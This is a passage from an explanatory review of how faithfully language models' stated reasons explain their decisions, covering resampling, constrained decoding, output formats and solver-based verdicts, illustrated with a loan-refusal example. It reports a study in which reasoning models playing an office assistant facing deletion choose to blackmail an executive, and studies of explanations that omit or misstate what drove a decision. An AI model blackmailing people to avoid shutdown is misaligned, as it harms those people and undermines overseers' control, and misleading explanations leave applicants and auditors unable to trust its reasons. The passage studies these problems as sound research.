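The accuracy of 74.3% is another sign of missing data, because no number of right answers out of 100 gives that figure. With 100 problems or fewer, only 26 out of 35, 52 out of 70 or 55 out of 74 rounds to it. But in Mehta's own breakdown, Claude loses 18 of its 78 right answers and gains 14 new ones when the number of samples rises to 20, which makes 74 out of 100. He has released his code and data, so someone could check this.

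That breakdown is also weaker evidence of overthinking than it seems. Mehta calls a problem easy if a model's single chain solved it, and reports that Claude "breaks" 23% of easy problems with 20 samples. But a problem that Claude solves 40% of the time will sometimes be labeled easy because the single chain happened to solve it, and a 20-run vote will then usually get it wrong. Similarly, some of the "hard" problems that GPT-5.2 later solved were probably ones it had failed by chance the first time.

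Without Claude, little is left. The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were not statistically significant. DeepSeek's rise from 0.44 to 0.54 was, according to Mehta, but its answers with reasoning barely changed, so this too probably came from variation in the early answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that voting makes reasoning more or less faithful. (The paper also gets Lanham and colleagues' result backwards, reporting that larger models were generally more faithful.)

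### Resampling to find out which reasons mattered

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence on what can be learned from many samples, though they do not study voting. They argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to understand a model's decision, because the model could have written many others. They go back to a chosen sentence, have the model regenerate the rest of the chain many times, and compare the final answers with and without that sentence.

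A model may make the same point again later, so they keep resampling until the point no longer appears anywhere in the chain. They then measure its effect as

effect = KL divergence between the answers without the point and the answers with it

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is 0 if they are identical.

In one experiment, four reasoning models play an office assistant that faces deletion and could blackmail the executive responsible. Some reasoning chains contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive. But these statements were easy to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing them had an effect of only 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to shifting a yes/no decision from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

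This shows that a model can state a striking reason that has almost no effect on what it does. Counting how many runs give a reason would not reveal how little that reason matters. Macar and colleagues caution that they examined only the text, so the result does not prove that the models had no drive for self-preservation.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Macar and colleagues chose eight résumé prompts on which the model's decision often varied, sampled 500 reasoning chains for each résumé and name, and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences saying the candidate was overqualified, for instance, made an interview much less likely.

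They also give an example of why counting is not enough. Chains containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Similarly, a reason that appears in most of a lender's refusals may be one the model writes once a refusal is already likely.

The names influenced which reasons the model generated. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men, or the reverse, tended to push the decision in the direction of the known bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. If this is right, "overqualified" may have been a real cause of a rejection but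 an incomplete explanation, because the name made the model more likely to generate that reason.

Macar and colleagues found something similar with hints. They collected 40 chains in which DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B gave a wrong answer suggested by a professor but did not mention the professor. They removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the opening sentences of each chain and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the original chain they included, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". A reader who checks such a chain may find no false statement, and seeing one chain from a 20-run vote would not help her.

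The same study gives reason for caution about tests that insert mistakes or other foreign text into a chain of thought. In the blackmail scenario, inserting sentences written by people or copied from other chains changed the final decision very little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A test that uses handwritten edits may therefore suggest that a model's reasoning has little effect on its decision, when this is only true of text that doesn't fit the chain.

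The lender with 14 refusals could use resampling to check the most common reason directly. It could take the runs that cite debt, resample them until debt no longer appears, and count the refusals again. If refusals fall from 70% to 40%, debt belongs in the explanation. If they fall only to 68%, the model would probably have refused anyway. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the blackmail experiment needed 100 new completions for every sentence of every chain. A lender could do that for an occasional audit, but probably not for every applicant who asks why it turned her down.

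## Fixed formats for explanations

A lender that wants to count the reasons its model gives can have the model output them in a fixed format. Developers already use fixed formats for many other kinds of output so that programs can find each part.

### From templates to closed lists

The simplest format is a template, such as "We refused this application because of ___". Only the words in the blank change with the reason for the decision, so templates can make explanations look more consistent than they are. If a letter has 20 fixed words and five that the model chooses, any two letters will share at least 80% of their words, even if one gives debt as the reason and the other gives a postcode.

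A template also fixes the number of reasons. If there is one blank, an applicant who lost points for both her debt and her postcode gets an incomplete explanation. If there are three, a model that refused someone solely because of debt must still give two more reasons.

Many developers use JSON instead, a text format that labels each piece of content, as in {"reason": "heavy debt", "decision": "refuse"}. The reason can be any text. A stricter format requires an exact quotation from the input, which would have prevented the misquotation in Zhao and Daumé's hotel example. But an accurate quotation may have nothing to do with the decision, and some reasons cannot be quoted, such as an applicant's failure to list her employer.

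The strictest format is a closed list from which the model has to choose its reason. Closed lists make reasons easier to test, because each reason can correspond to one line of the application, and a tester can change that line to see whether the decision changes. However, a short list raises repeat consistency automatically. A model that picked at random from four reasons would give the same reason in two runs 25% of the time.

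### How constrained decoding works

A model may ignore a format that the prompt asks for. Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it. The developer first writes a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines the valid texts. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the rest as a loop, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A parser, which is a program that applies the grammar, reads the output so far and finds every token that could validly come next.
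2. The model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero, a step known as masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and starts again, until the output is complete.

The new probability of a valid token is

new P(token) = P(token) ÷ (total P of all valid tokens)

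Suppose the next token is "postcode" with probability 0.6, "debt" with 0.3 and "income" with 0.1, and the list of reasons doesn't include postcodes. Masking removes "postcode", which raises the probability of "debt" to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and "income" to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that constrained decoding works with any method of picking tokens, as long as the software has access to the probabilities. It can also save time, because when the grammar allows only one next token, as in the middle of a field name, the software can add it without running the model. Geng and colleagues found that with Guidance, a framework that does this, the median time per token fell from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds on one set of formats.

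The guarantee holds only if the software enforces the format correctly. In the same tests, the best framework produced valid output for 41% of a collection of complicated formats from real projects, compared with 13% for the model alone. Some frameworks let invalid output through, and others blocked output that the format allowed. A lender would soon notice a reason that wasn't on its list, but it might never notice that the software was blocking one of the listed reasons.

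### How masking can change the stated reason

Suppose a lender's list includes "short credit history" and "late payments", but not "short time in current job". The model starts its reason with "short" 60% of the time and "late" 40% of the time. After "short", it writes "credit history" 10% of the time and "time in current job" the other 90%. After "late", it always writes "payments".

One way to enforce the list is to sample complete reasons and discard any not on it, a method that *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls rejection sampling. "Short credit history" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "late payments" has a probability of 0.4, so "late payments" makes up 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or 87%, of the reasons that remain.

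Token-by-token masking gives a very different result. Both "short" and "late" can begin a listed reason, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If the model picks "short", the mask then blocks "time", leaving only "credit".

| Reason | No restriction | Discard invalid reasons | Mask token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time in current job | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Short credit history | 6% | 13% | 60% |
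| Late payments | 40% | 87% | 40% |

At temperature 0, the model would generate "short" every time, so its explanation would always cite a short credit history. Its repeat consistency would be perfect, even though this reason would appear in only 6% of runs sampled without the list.

Masking can distort the model's probabilities because the mask checks only whether the text so far could still become valid, not how likely that is. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a model that considers 17 valid strings equally likely. Each should have a probability of 1/17. But if, for example, only one of them starts with 0 and the model is equally likely to pick 0 or 1 as its first digit, that string's probability rises to 1/2.

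Masking can also change a number. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that doesn't allow commas. With the comma blocked, the model might write "890000". In an explanation of a loan refusal, this error would overstate the applicant's debt tenfold.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Rejection sampling keeps the valid reasons in the right proportions, but it wastes computation. The example above would take about two attempts per valid reason. If only one output in a thousand were valid, each valid reason would take about a thousand attempts.

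Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for the same proportions without discarding so much text. It weights each token by the chance that the output will end up valid:

weight of a token = P(token) × P(the finished output is valid, given that token)

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* calls the second factor expected future grammaticality. In the example, "short" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "late" gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these weights become 13% and 87%, the same probabilities as with rejection sampling.

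The second factor isn't known in advance, so the software has to estimate it. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with an overestimate and lowers it as earlier samples reveal which beginnings lead to invalid text. In the example, ASAp would first treat "short" as safe, then choose it less often after finding that 90% of its continuations are off the list.

*GrammarRL* (2026) notes that exact calculation is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid ways to finish the text. It instead trains the model by reinforcement learning while the mask is on, with a reward for each complete output. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that the distortion also affects speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them.

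These methods are unnecessary when the list of reasons is short. With 12 reasons, for example, the software can compute the probability of each complete reason and rescale the 12 probabilities to sum to 1. It could also give each reason a single-token code, so that no choice can lead to a dead end.

Grammar-aligned decoding preserves the model's relative probabilities for the valid explanations. This is an improvement if those probabilities are related to what drove the decision. If the model has simply learned to write "late payments" in refusal letters, the method will only reproduce that pattern more accurately.

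### The dispute over accuracy

Asking a model to explain its answer in a fixed format can change both the reason it gives and the answer it is supposed to explain.

The dispute over whether fixed formats harm reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models and found that fixed formats made them worse at reasoning tasks. Stricter formats generally did more harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, solved 76.0% of GSM8K's school maths problems in free text but only 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields.

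Four papers from 2026 disagree about the cause:

- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, find losses in open-weight models, mostly from the request for a format and not from the masking.
- Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, finds that enforcing a format makes small models write valid output with wrong answers in it.
- Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formats hurt only models that are near the limit of their ability.
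- Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, find that masking does no harm, and often helps, if the prompt and the required format stay the same.

The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. In the middle column, the prompt includes an instruction to use the format, but the software doesn't enforce it.

| Study and test | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
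|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini on GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open-weight models | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Ray, average of three small models | – | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Ray, Qwen2.5-1.5B on calendar entries | – | 91.5 | 48.0 |
| Fan, Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard maths | 88.7 | 52.5 | – |
| Fan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard maths | 89.3 | 88.7 | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K | – | 85.3 | 88.3 |

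Much of the disagreement between papers comes from comparing different columns. The rest depends on whether the model can reason before it answers, how complicated the format is, and how the researchers score output that a program can't read.

### Writing the answer before the reason

One of Tam and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, where the provider's software ensures valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response to this task. It therefore answered without reasoning first, and did much worse than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. The developer had presumably meant the reasons to be chains of thought, but they were post-hoc explanations. A program that looks up JSON fields by name would not reveal this problem, because it works the same whichever field comes first.

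*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a similar case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. (The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.) It answered correctly in all 20 runs with a short prompt that told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. When the same instruction was part of a commercial product's much longer prompt, the model failed in all 20 runs with one version and in 14 of 20 with another. The longer prompts also told the model to lead with specifics. In one run, it wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then an analysis that correctly identified the need to bring the car. This is only one question, and the prompts differed in many other ways, but it shows how an answer-first format can produce an explanation that contradicts the answer.

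In Fan's experiments, accuracy fell most when the format left no room for reasoning. On 100 hard maths problems, GPT-4o scored 17% when it could give only an answer in JSON and 59% when the format included one field for reasoning. GPT-4o mini fell from 60% in free text to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because in practice it wrote no reasoning before the call.

Putting the reason field before the answer field is an easy fix, and a grammar that constrains decoding can enforce this order. However, the answer still may not depend on the reason.

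### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues gave models the same prompts with and without enforcement, to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it through masking. They used maths, science and logic questions and four formats, including JSON. For the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered scores by about 4 points on average. Enforcing it lowered them by less than 2 more and raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Better masking, such as grammar-aligned decoding, could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

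Some effects were larger than the average. On maths problems, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when asked to use JSON and 11.0 when software enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the same problems when the software enforced XML, another labelled format. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. It did not have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered structured output only in that format. Three recent closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when a format was requested but not enforced.

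Nguyen and colleagues also kept the prompt the same, and they prove that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. The probability of a valid answer after masking is

P(answer with masking) = P(answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the total probability of the valid tokens at step t, before rescaling. No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of a valid answer can only rise or stay the same. The proof assumes that the correct answer is valid and that the model has already written the same reasoning in both cases.

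This is consistent with the example of the short credit history. Masking left "late payments" at 0.4 ÷ (1 × 1) = 0.4 and raised "short credit history" from 0.06 to 0.06 ÷ (1 × 0.1) = 0.6. Masking never lowers a correct reason's probability, but it can raise an incorrect reason's probability much more than a correct one's.

Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the output doesn't follow the required format exactly, and the size of the gains they report depends on this rule. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K with format enforcement, because without it the program could read only 0.2% of the model's outputs. Qwen3-4B gained 3 points, about the same as the rise in its share of readable outputs. Lee and colleagues searched unreadable outputs for an answer, so their scores are closer to a measure of reasoning. Unreadable output may also explain one of the worst results from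 2024, in which Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of its JSON responses to those problems.

Masking did improve some answers that were already readable. In one set-up of the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when masking enforced only the format, and 71.0% when it also required exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, it answered "oyaa", which followed from its stated reasoning. This correction depended on the developer knowing how long the answer had to be.

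### Valid output with wrong answers

Ray's main experiment tested three models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Without enforcement, many of the correct answers were in malformed JSON that a program couldn't have used. If those answers count as wrong, accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement.

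The calendar result is harder to explain. Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without format enforcement, yet enforcement cut accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 incorrect entries, 102 had only the meeting length wrong, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

Ray presents this as a drawback of hard constraints on small models, but masking alone can't explain it. If the model was already writing only valid entries, the decoder should have had almost nothing to mask. The decoder may have blocked something that the validity check accepted, such as a different order of fields, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. Nearly all the errors were in one field, which also looks more like a specific fault than a general loss of ability.

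Either way, the result shows that correctly formatted output can still be wrong. A calendar program would accept the 180-minute meeting, and a lender's software would accept a false reason if it were in the right field.

### Complicated formats and token limits

Fan used a much more demanding format than the other researchers. Its instructions were 1,774 characters long, with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. To measure how much of the effect came from the longer instructions, Fan also tried a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a simple prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON format. GPT-4o mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%, respectively.

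Most of Haiku's loss came from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the original limit, and raising it made almost no difference. Fan attributes the remaining loss to "capacity competition", meaning that writing valid JSON uses up some of the ability a model needs to solve the problem.

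Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main example of a model with spare capacity. In free text, it was about as accurate as Haiku but needed far fewer tokens (a median of 94, compared with 665, on problems both solved), and using JSON did not reduce its accuracy. But when Fan later repeated the test with the same format, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service and keeps the original score. That may be right, since Sonnet's other scores were stable, but if the later scores are accurate, much of the evidence that JSON does not harm Sonnet's accuracy is lost.

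The effect of complexity is clearer. With a light format, which had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text in the same batch. This explains why it did badly in Fan's main test but its score did not drop in Lee and colleagues' test, where the formats had the same two fields. A two-field format is enough for a lender that wants a reason and a decision.

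### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues, Ray, and Fan all recommend letting the model reason freely before it fills in a format. Lee and colleagues had their open-weight models answer in free text, then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting the models think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. In Fan's experiments, reasoning before formatting recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

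Letting a model reason freely before it fills in a fixed format is good for accuracy but can be bad for explanations. The reader sees a formatted summary of the reasoning, written after the answer, which can leave out factors that affected the answer. For example, if the chain of thought considers both an applicant's debt and postcode, a single reason field may include only the debt. Young found that models acknowledged hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning traces, and a field of a few words would probably omit even more.

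The second call may also change the answer. For one model in Lee and colleagues' tests, the two-call version was 8 points more accurate on science questions than the free text it was supposed to convert. Copying an answer into JSON shouldn't correct it, so the scoring program may have missed some free-text answers, or the model may have re-solved some questions during the second call. If the model re-solved a question, the reasoning from the first call doesn't explain the final answer. A lender can avoid this by keeping the original decision and the full chain of thought alongside the formatted version.

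### Effects on consistency and faithfulness

These studies of the drawbacks of fixed formats all measure accuracy. They don't show whether formatted explanations are more faithful than free-text ones or agree more from run to run.

Asking for a format may change more decisions than the accuracy scores show. Lee and colleagues report that when the prompt asked for a format, models got wrong 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some answers would have changed on any second run, but a lender still shouldn't take a decision from a free-text run and the reason from a separate formatted run.

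The accuracy results may also overstate the harm from closed lists. Choosing a reason from a list is more like classification than competition maths, and Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode sometimes helped with classification. It substantially improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a task with 49 possible diagnoses. To check whether a format affects faithfulness, researchers could run the inserted-word test on the same decisions with free text, a JSON field and a closed list, and compare the scores.

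### When the real reason is not on the list

In the earlier example of masking, the model would have cited the postcode 60% of the time, debt 30% and income 10%. Suppose the postcode did cause the refusal, but the lender left it off the list of allowed reasons, perhaps because postcodes aren't supposed to affect its decisions. After masking, the model cites debt 75% of the time and income 25%, and at temperature 0 it always cites debt. Every explanation is false because the format prevents the model from giving the true one, and the applicant sees only an allowed reason in the right field.

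Grammar-aligned decoding doesn't help, because it also gives zero probability to anything not on the list. In the other example, "short time in current job" was the most common reason in the unrestricted runs, but neither way of enforcing the list could produce it.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails when the constraint excludes the correct answer. In a small experiment, they asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 81.6–94.6% to 76.0–85.8%, so the models usually chose a word with the right meaning.

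That is encouraging for a list that words a reason differently from the model. It is less relevant to a list that omits the reason, because every substitute in the experiment was close in meaning to a blocked label. If "postcode" is missing, "debt" and "income" are not close substitutes. Even a close substitute can mislead. If the real reason is the applicant's short time in her current job, but the list lacks it and the model picks "low income" instead, she may look for a better-paid job when she should stay where she is.

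An "other" option with space for free text would at least let the model give the true reason, though it might seldom do so. The lender could also record how much probability the list excludes. In the postcode example, the software removes 0.6 before it rescales the rest, which suggests that the list is missing something. When reasons are several words long, the lender would need to check complete reasons, because the first mask may exclude nothing, as with "short" and "late". It could do this by sampling some explanations without the list and counting how many fall outside it.

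These checks can only find reasons that would appear in the model's explanations if the format allowed them. If its free-text explanations never mention postcodes, the excluded probability will be close to zero, and the lender will have to change the postcode on some applications and rerun them to test whether postcodes affect the decisions.

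## Making the verdict follow from the stated reasoning

A lender can have its model write the reason before the decision, but the decision may still not depend on the reason. Some researchers address this by having the model write its reasoning as code or as a list of scored arguments, from which a program computes the verdict. Weaker designs leave the verdict to the model but try to make it depend more on the reasoning.

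### Letting a solver compute the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an answer that doesn't follow from its chain of thought. In a maths problem about Lego sets, the model calculates a total of $200 and then answers 0, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

Their method has two stages. In the first, called translation, a language model turns the question into a program with comments in English. In the second, a solver (ordinary software such as a Python interpreter) runs the program and returns the answer. One question says that Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and that Rob takes two hours. Without its comments, the main part of the program is

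minutes_rob = 2 * 60
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40

The solver returns 280, which is correct. An ordinary chain of thought gave 120 because of an arithmetic error. The program is also a faithful account of how the solver reached 280, and running it again will always give 280.

The method also works for some questions that aren't about numbers. For "Would an apple sink in water?", the model writes a density of 0.75 for apples and 1 for water, plus a rule that the apple sinks if it is denser. The solver then returns "no".

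With OpenAI's Codex as the translator and no voting, this method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. On GSM8K's school maths problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3%. Accuracy there fell to 21.5% when Codex wrote the same kind of program but had to work out the result itself instead of using the solver.

That result is a reason to be cautious about designs that use symbols without a solver. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) prompts a model to translate a question into symbols and then solve it step by step. This may help the model reason, but nothing ensures that the answer follows from the symbols. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) keeps the solver and extends the idea to four kinds, for different types of logical problem.

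### A loan decided by a formula

Many decisions involve weighing reasons for and against, which is hard to write as a short program. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for judging whether a claim is true. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim and scores each one between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computes the claim's strength from these scores, and the program labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

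The formula first combines the arguments on each side:

combined score = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the scores of the individual arguments. The claim also has a starting score, which can be a neutral 0.5. If the combined score for the claim is higher than the one against it,

strength = start + (1 − start) × (for − against)

and if the score against is higher,

strength = start − start × (against − for)

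Suppose the claim is "This applicant will repay the loan", with a starting score of 0.5. The model writes one argument for the claim, that the applicant has had the same job for six years (0.6), and two against it, that she has heavy debt (0.5) and that she missed some payments last year (0.4). The combined score against is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which is 0.1 higher than the score in favor. The claim's final strength is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the program refuses the loan, as it will every time it gets these three scores.

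The lender can also work out which arguments mattered by removing each one in turn.

| Arguments | Score for | Score against | Strength | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Without heavy debt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Approve |
| Without missed payments | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Approve |
| Without steady job | 0 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Refuse |

The refusal required both the debt and the missed payments, so a good explanation would name both. Finding this out takes three short calculations here, but for an ordinary language model it would take many reruns and still give only an estimate.

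The formula assumes that each argument makes a separate point, which is questionable. If the model makes the same point about debt three times in different words, with a score of 0.5 each time, the combined score is 0.875, the same as for three separate problems. Freedman and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this by allowing only one argument for and one against each statement.

### How much the arguments contribute

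Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims about common misconceptions, claims that require several facts, and medical claims. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven models. Guessing would get 50%. The argument columns are for the simplest version of the method, with one argument on each side.

| Claims | Model's confidence score alone | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model sets the start |
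|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 72 | 74 | 67 | 74 |
| Several facts | 65 | 68 | 60 | 66 |
| Medical | 59 | 62 | 55 | 58 |

They conclude that the method performs comparably to a chain of thought. This is roughly true of the last column, where the model also scores the claim itself and the formula starts from that score. But the model gives no reasons for that score, and the arguments may do little to change it. If the model starts at 0.9, the case against the claim has to outscore the case for it by more than 0.44 to reverse the verdict. On these averages, adding the arguments changed accuracy by at most about one point compared with using the model's confidence alone.

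With a neutral start, the verdict depends only on the arguments, but accuracy is 7 or 8 points lower than with a chain of thought. Ties may account for part of the loss, because equal scores on both sides leave the claim at exactly 0.5, which counts as false. Still, the arguments and their scores seem to leave out much of the information these models have about a claim. A lender would have to choose between a more accurate verdict that rests partly on an unexplained number and a less accurate one that it can fully explain.

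### Hidden influences before the calculation

The main objection to both designs is that only the last step is transparent. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque", since nobody can see why the model wrote the program it did. *Logic-LM* (2023), which also uses a solver, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

In the loan example, the applicant's postcode could affect the scores. Suppose the model gives her missed payments a score of 0.4, but would have given them 0.1 if she had lived elsewhere. The combined score against her would then have been 0.55 and the strength 0.525, so she would have got the loan. The postcode caused the refusal, yet it appears in none of the arguments. The formula correctly shows how the 0.4 affected the decision, but not why the model gave that score.

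The same can happen with code. A model might write a program that refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, but set the limit at 50% for those from a richer area. In the extreme case, the model decides first and writes a program to match. *Once Upon an Input* (2025), which has a model write a new program for each question, tries to prevent this by instructing the model that the code should not "just return the answer or perform all reasoning in comments". A program that only returns "refuse" would still be a faithful explanation in the narrow sense that running it produced the refusal.

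The comments are another weak point. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the solver runs only the code, and the main experiments didn't check that the English comments match it. A comment could mention debt above a line of code that tests the postcode, and a reader who can't program would believe the comment. Lyu and colleagues tried some automatic checks on maths problems, such as whether the code uses the earlier results that the comment lists. Depending on the dataset, 1% to 8.9% of outputs failed at least one check. A program that passes could still have a misleading comment, because the checks don't compare the comment's meaning with the code.

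Repeated runs can also give different verdicts, because the model may write a different program or different scores each time. If it scored the applicant's debt at 0.3 on a second run, the strength would be 0.51 and she would get the loan. Lyu and colleagues found that sampling 40 programs per question and voting on the answers raised accuracy on family-relationship puzzles from 58.9% to 71.9%, which would be impossible if all the programs for a question gave the same answer. As with chains of thought, no single program explains the outcome of a vote.

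### Inspecting and contesting the inputs

Still, the program, facts and scores are visible, so people can check and dispute them. If the applicant shows that the missed payments were the bank's mistake, the lender can delete that argument and the formula will approve the loan. With an ordinary chain of thought, the lender could correct the text and still get the same answer.

Freedman and colleagues describe a similar case in which their system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an argument that scored 0.9. A user who noticed the faulty reasoning could change the verdict to true by lowering the score to 0.5.

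They also prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim, or adding a new one, can never make the claim weaker, and that doing the same with an argument against it can never make it stronger. This guarantee is useful, but it still allows a correction to have no effect. If one argument against the loan has a score of 1, the combined score against it is 1 whatever the other arguments are, so disproving the missed payments would change nothing. Freedman and colleagues mention another formula that meets a stricter version of the guarantee. The 2025 paper *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* is also about disputing verdicts of this kind.

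How well people can check these inputs is less certain. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers with programming experience to check programs that had produced correct answers. The workers rated 92% of the programs for maths problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA's yes/no questions, where a program with false facts can easily get the right answer. One such program relied on the statement that "Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India". A reader can see and correct this error. But on questions about dates, about 42% of the errors that workers reported were not errors, often because the workers had misunderstood a Python library, and most loan applicants would probably do worse.

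A single applicant also can't see that someone from another postcode got a lower score for the same missed payments. The lender or a regulator could detect this by changing the postcode on her application and comparing all the scores. This test works on any model, but here it would also show which scores the postcode affected. Another option is to write one rule for everyone and have the model only extract facts such as income and debt. The model could still misreport a fact, but it couldn't choose a stricter limit for one applicant.

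*MArgE* (2025) builds on Freedman and colleagues' design by combining arguments from several language models. This might dilute one model's bias, but not a bias that all the models share.

### Answering sub-questions separately

Another way to keep out a hidden influence is to remove it from the prompts the model reasons from. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) has the model split a question into simpler ones, answer each in a separate prompt, and then use those answers to answer the original question. For instance, the model splits "Did The Shins form before Paramore?" into "When did The Shins form?" and "When did Paramore form?" If the user has hinted at an answer to the original question, the prompts for those two sub-questions don't contain the hint.

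Using an early Claude model and 1,200 questions, they compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers the sub-questions in one continuous text.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
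| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate prompts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The middle row shows that writing sub-questions in one text made the answer depend much more on the reasoning but also made the model more vulnerable to the hint. The hint presumably influenced the reasoning, which the model then followed. Separate prompts limited the hint's effect much better, so the benefit seems to come from hiding the hint rather than from the question-and-answer format.

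Some of the effect remained, probably because the model still has the original question when it writes the sub-questions and the final answer. The final answer can also ignore the sub-answers, since no solver forces the model to use them. Even with separate prompts, about two thirds of the answers stayed the same when a mistake was added to the reasoning.

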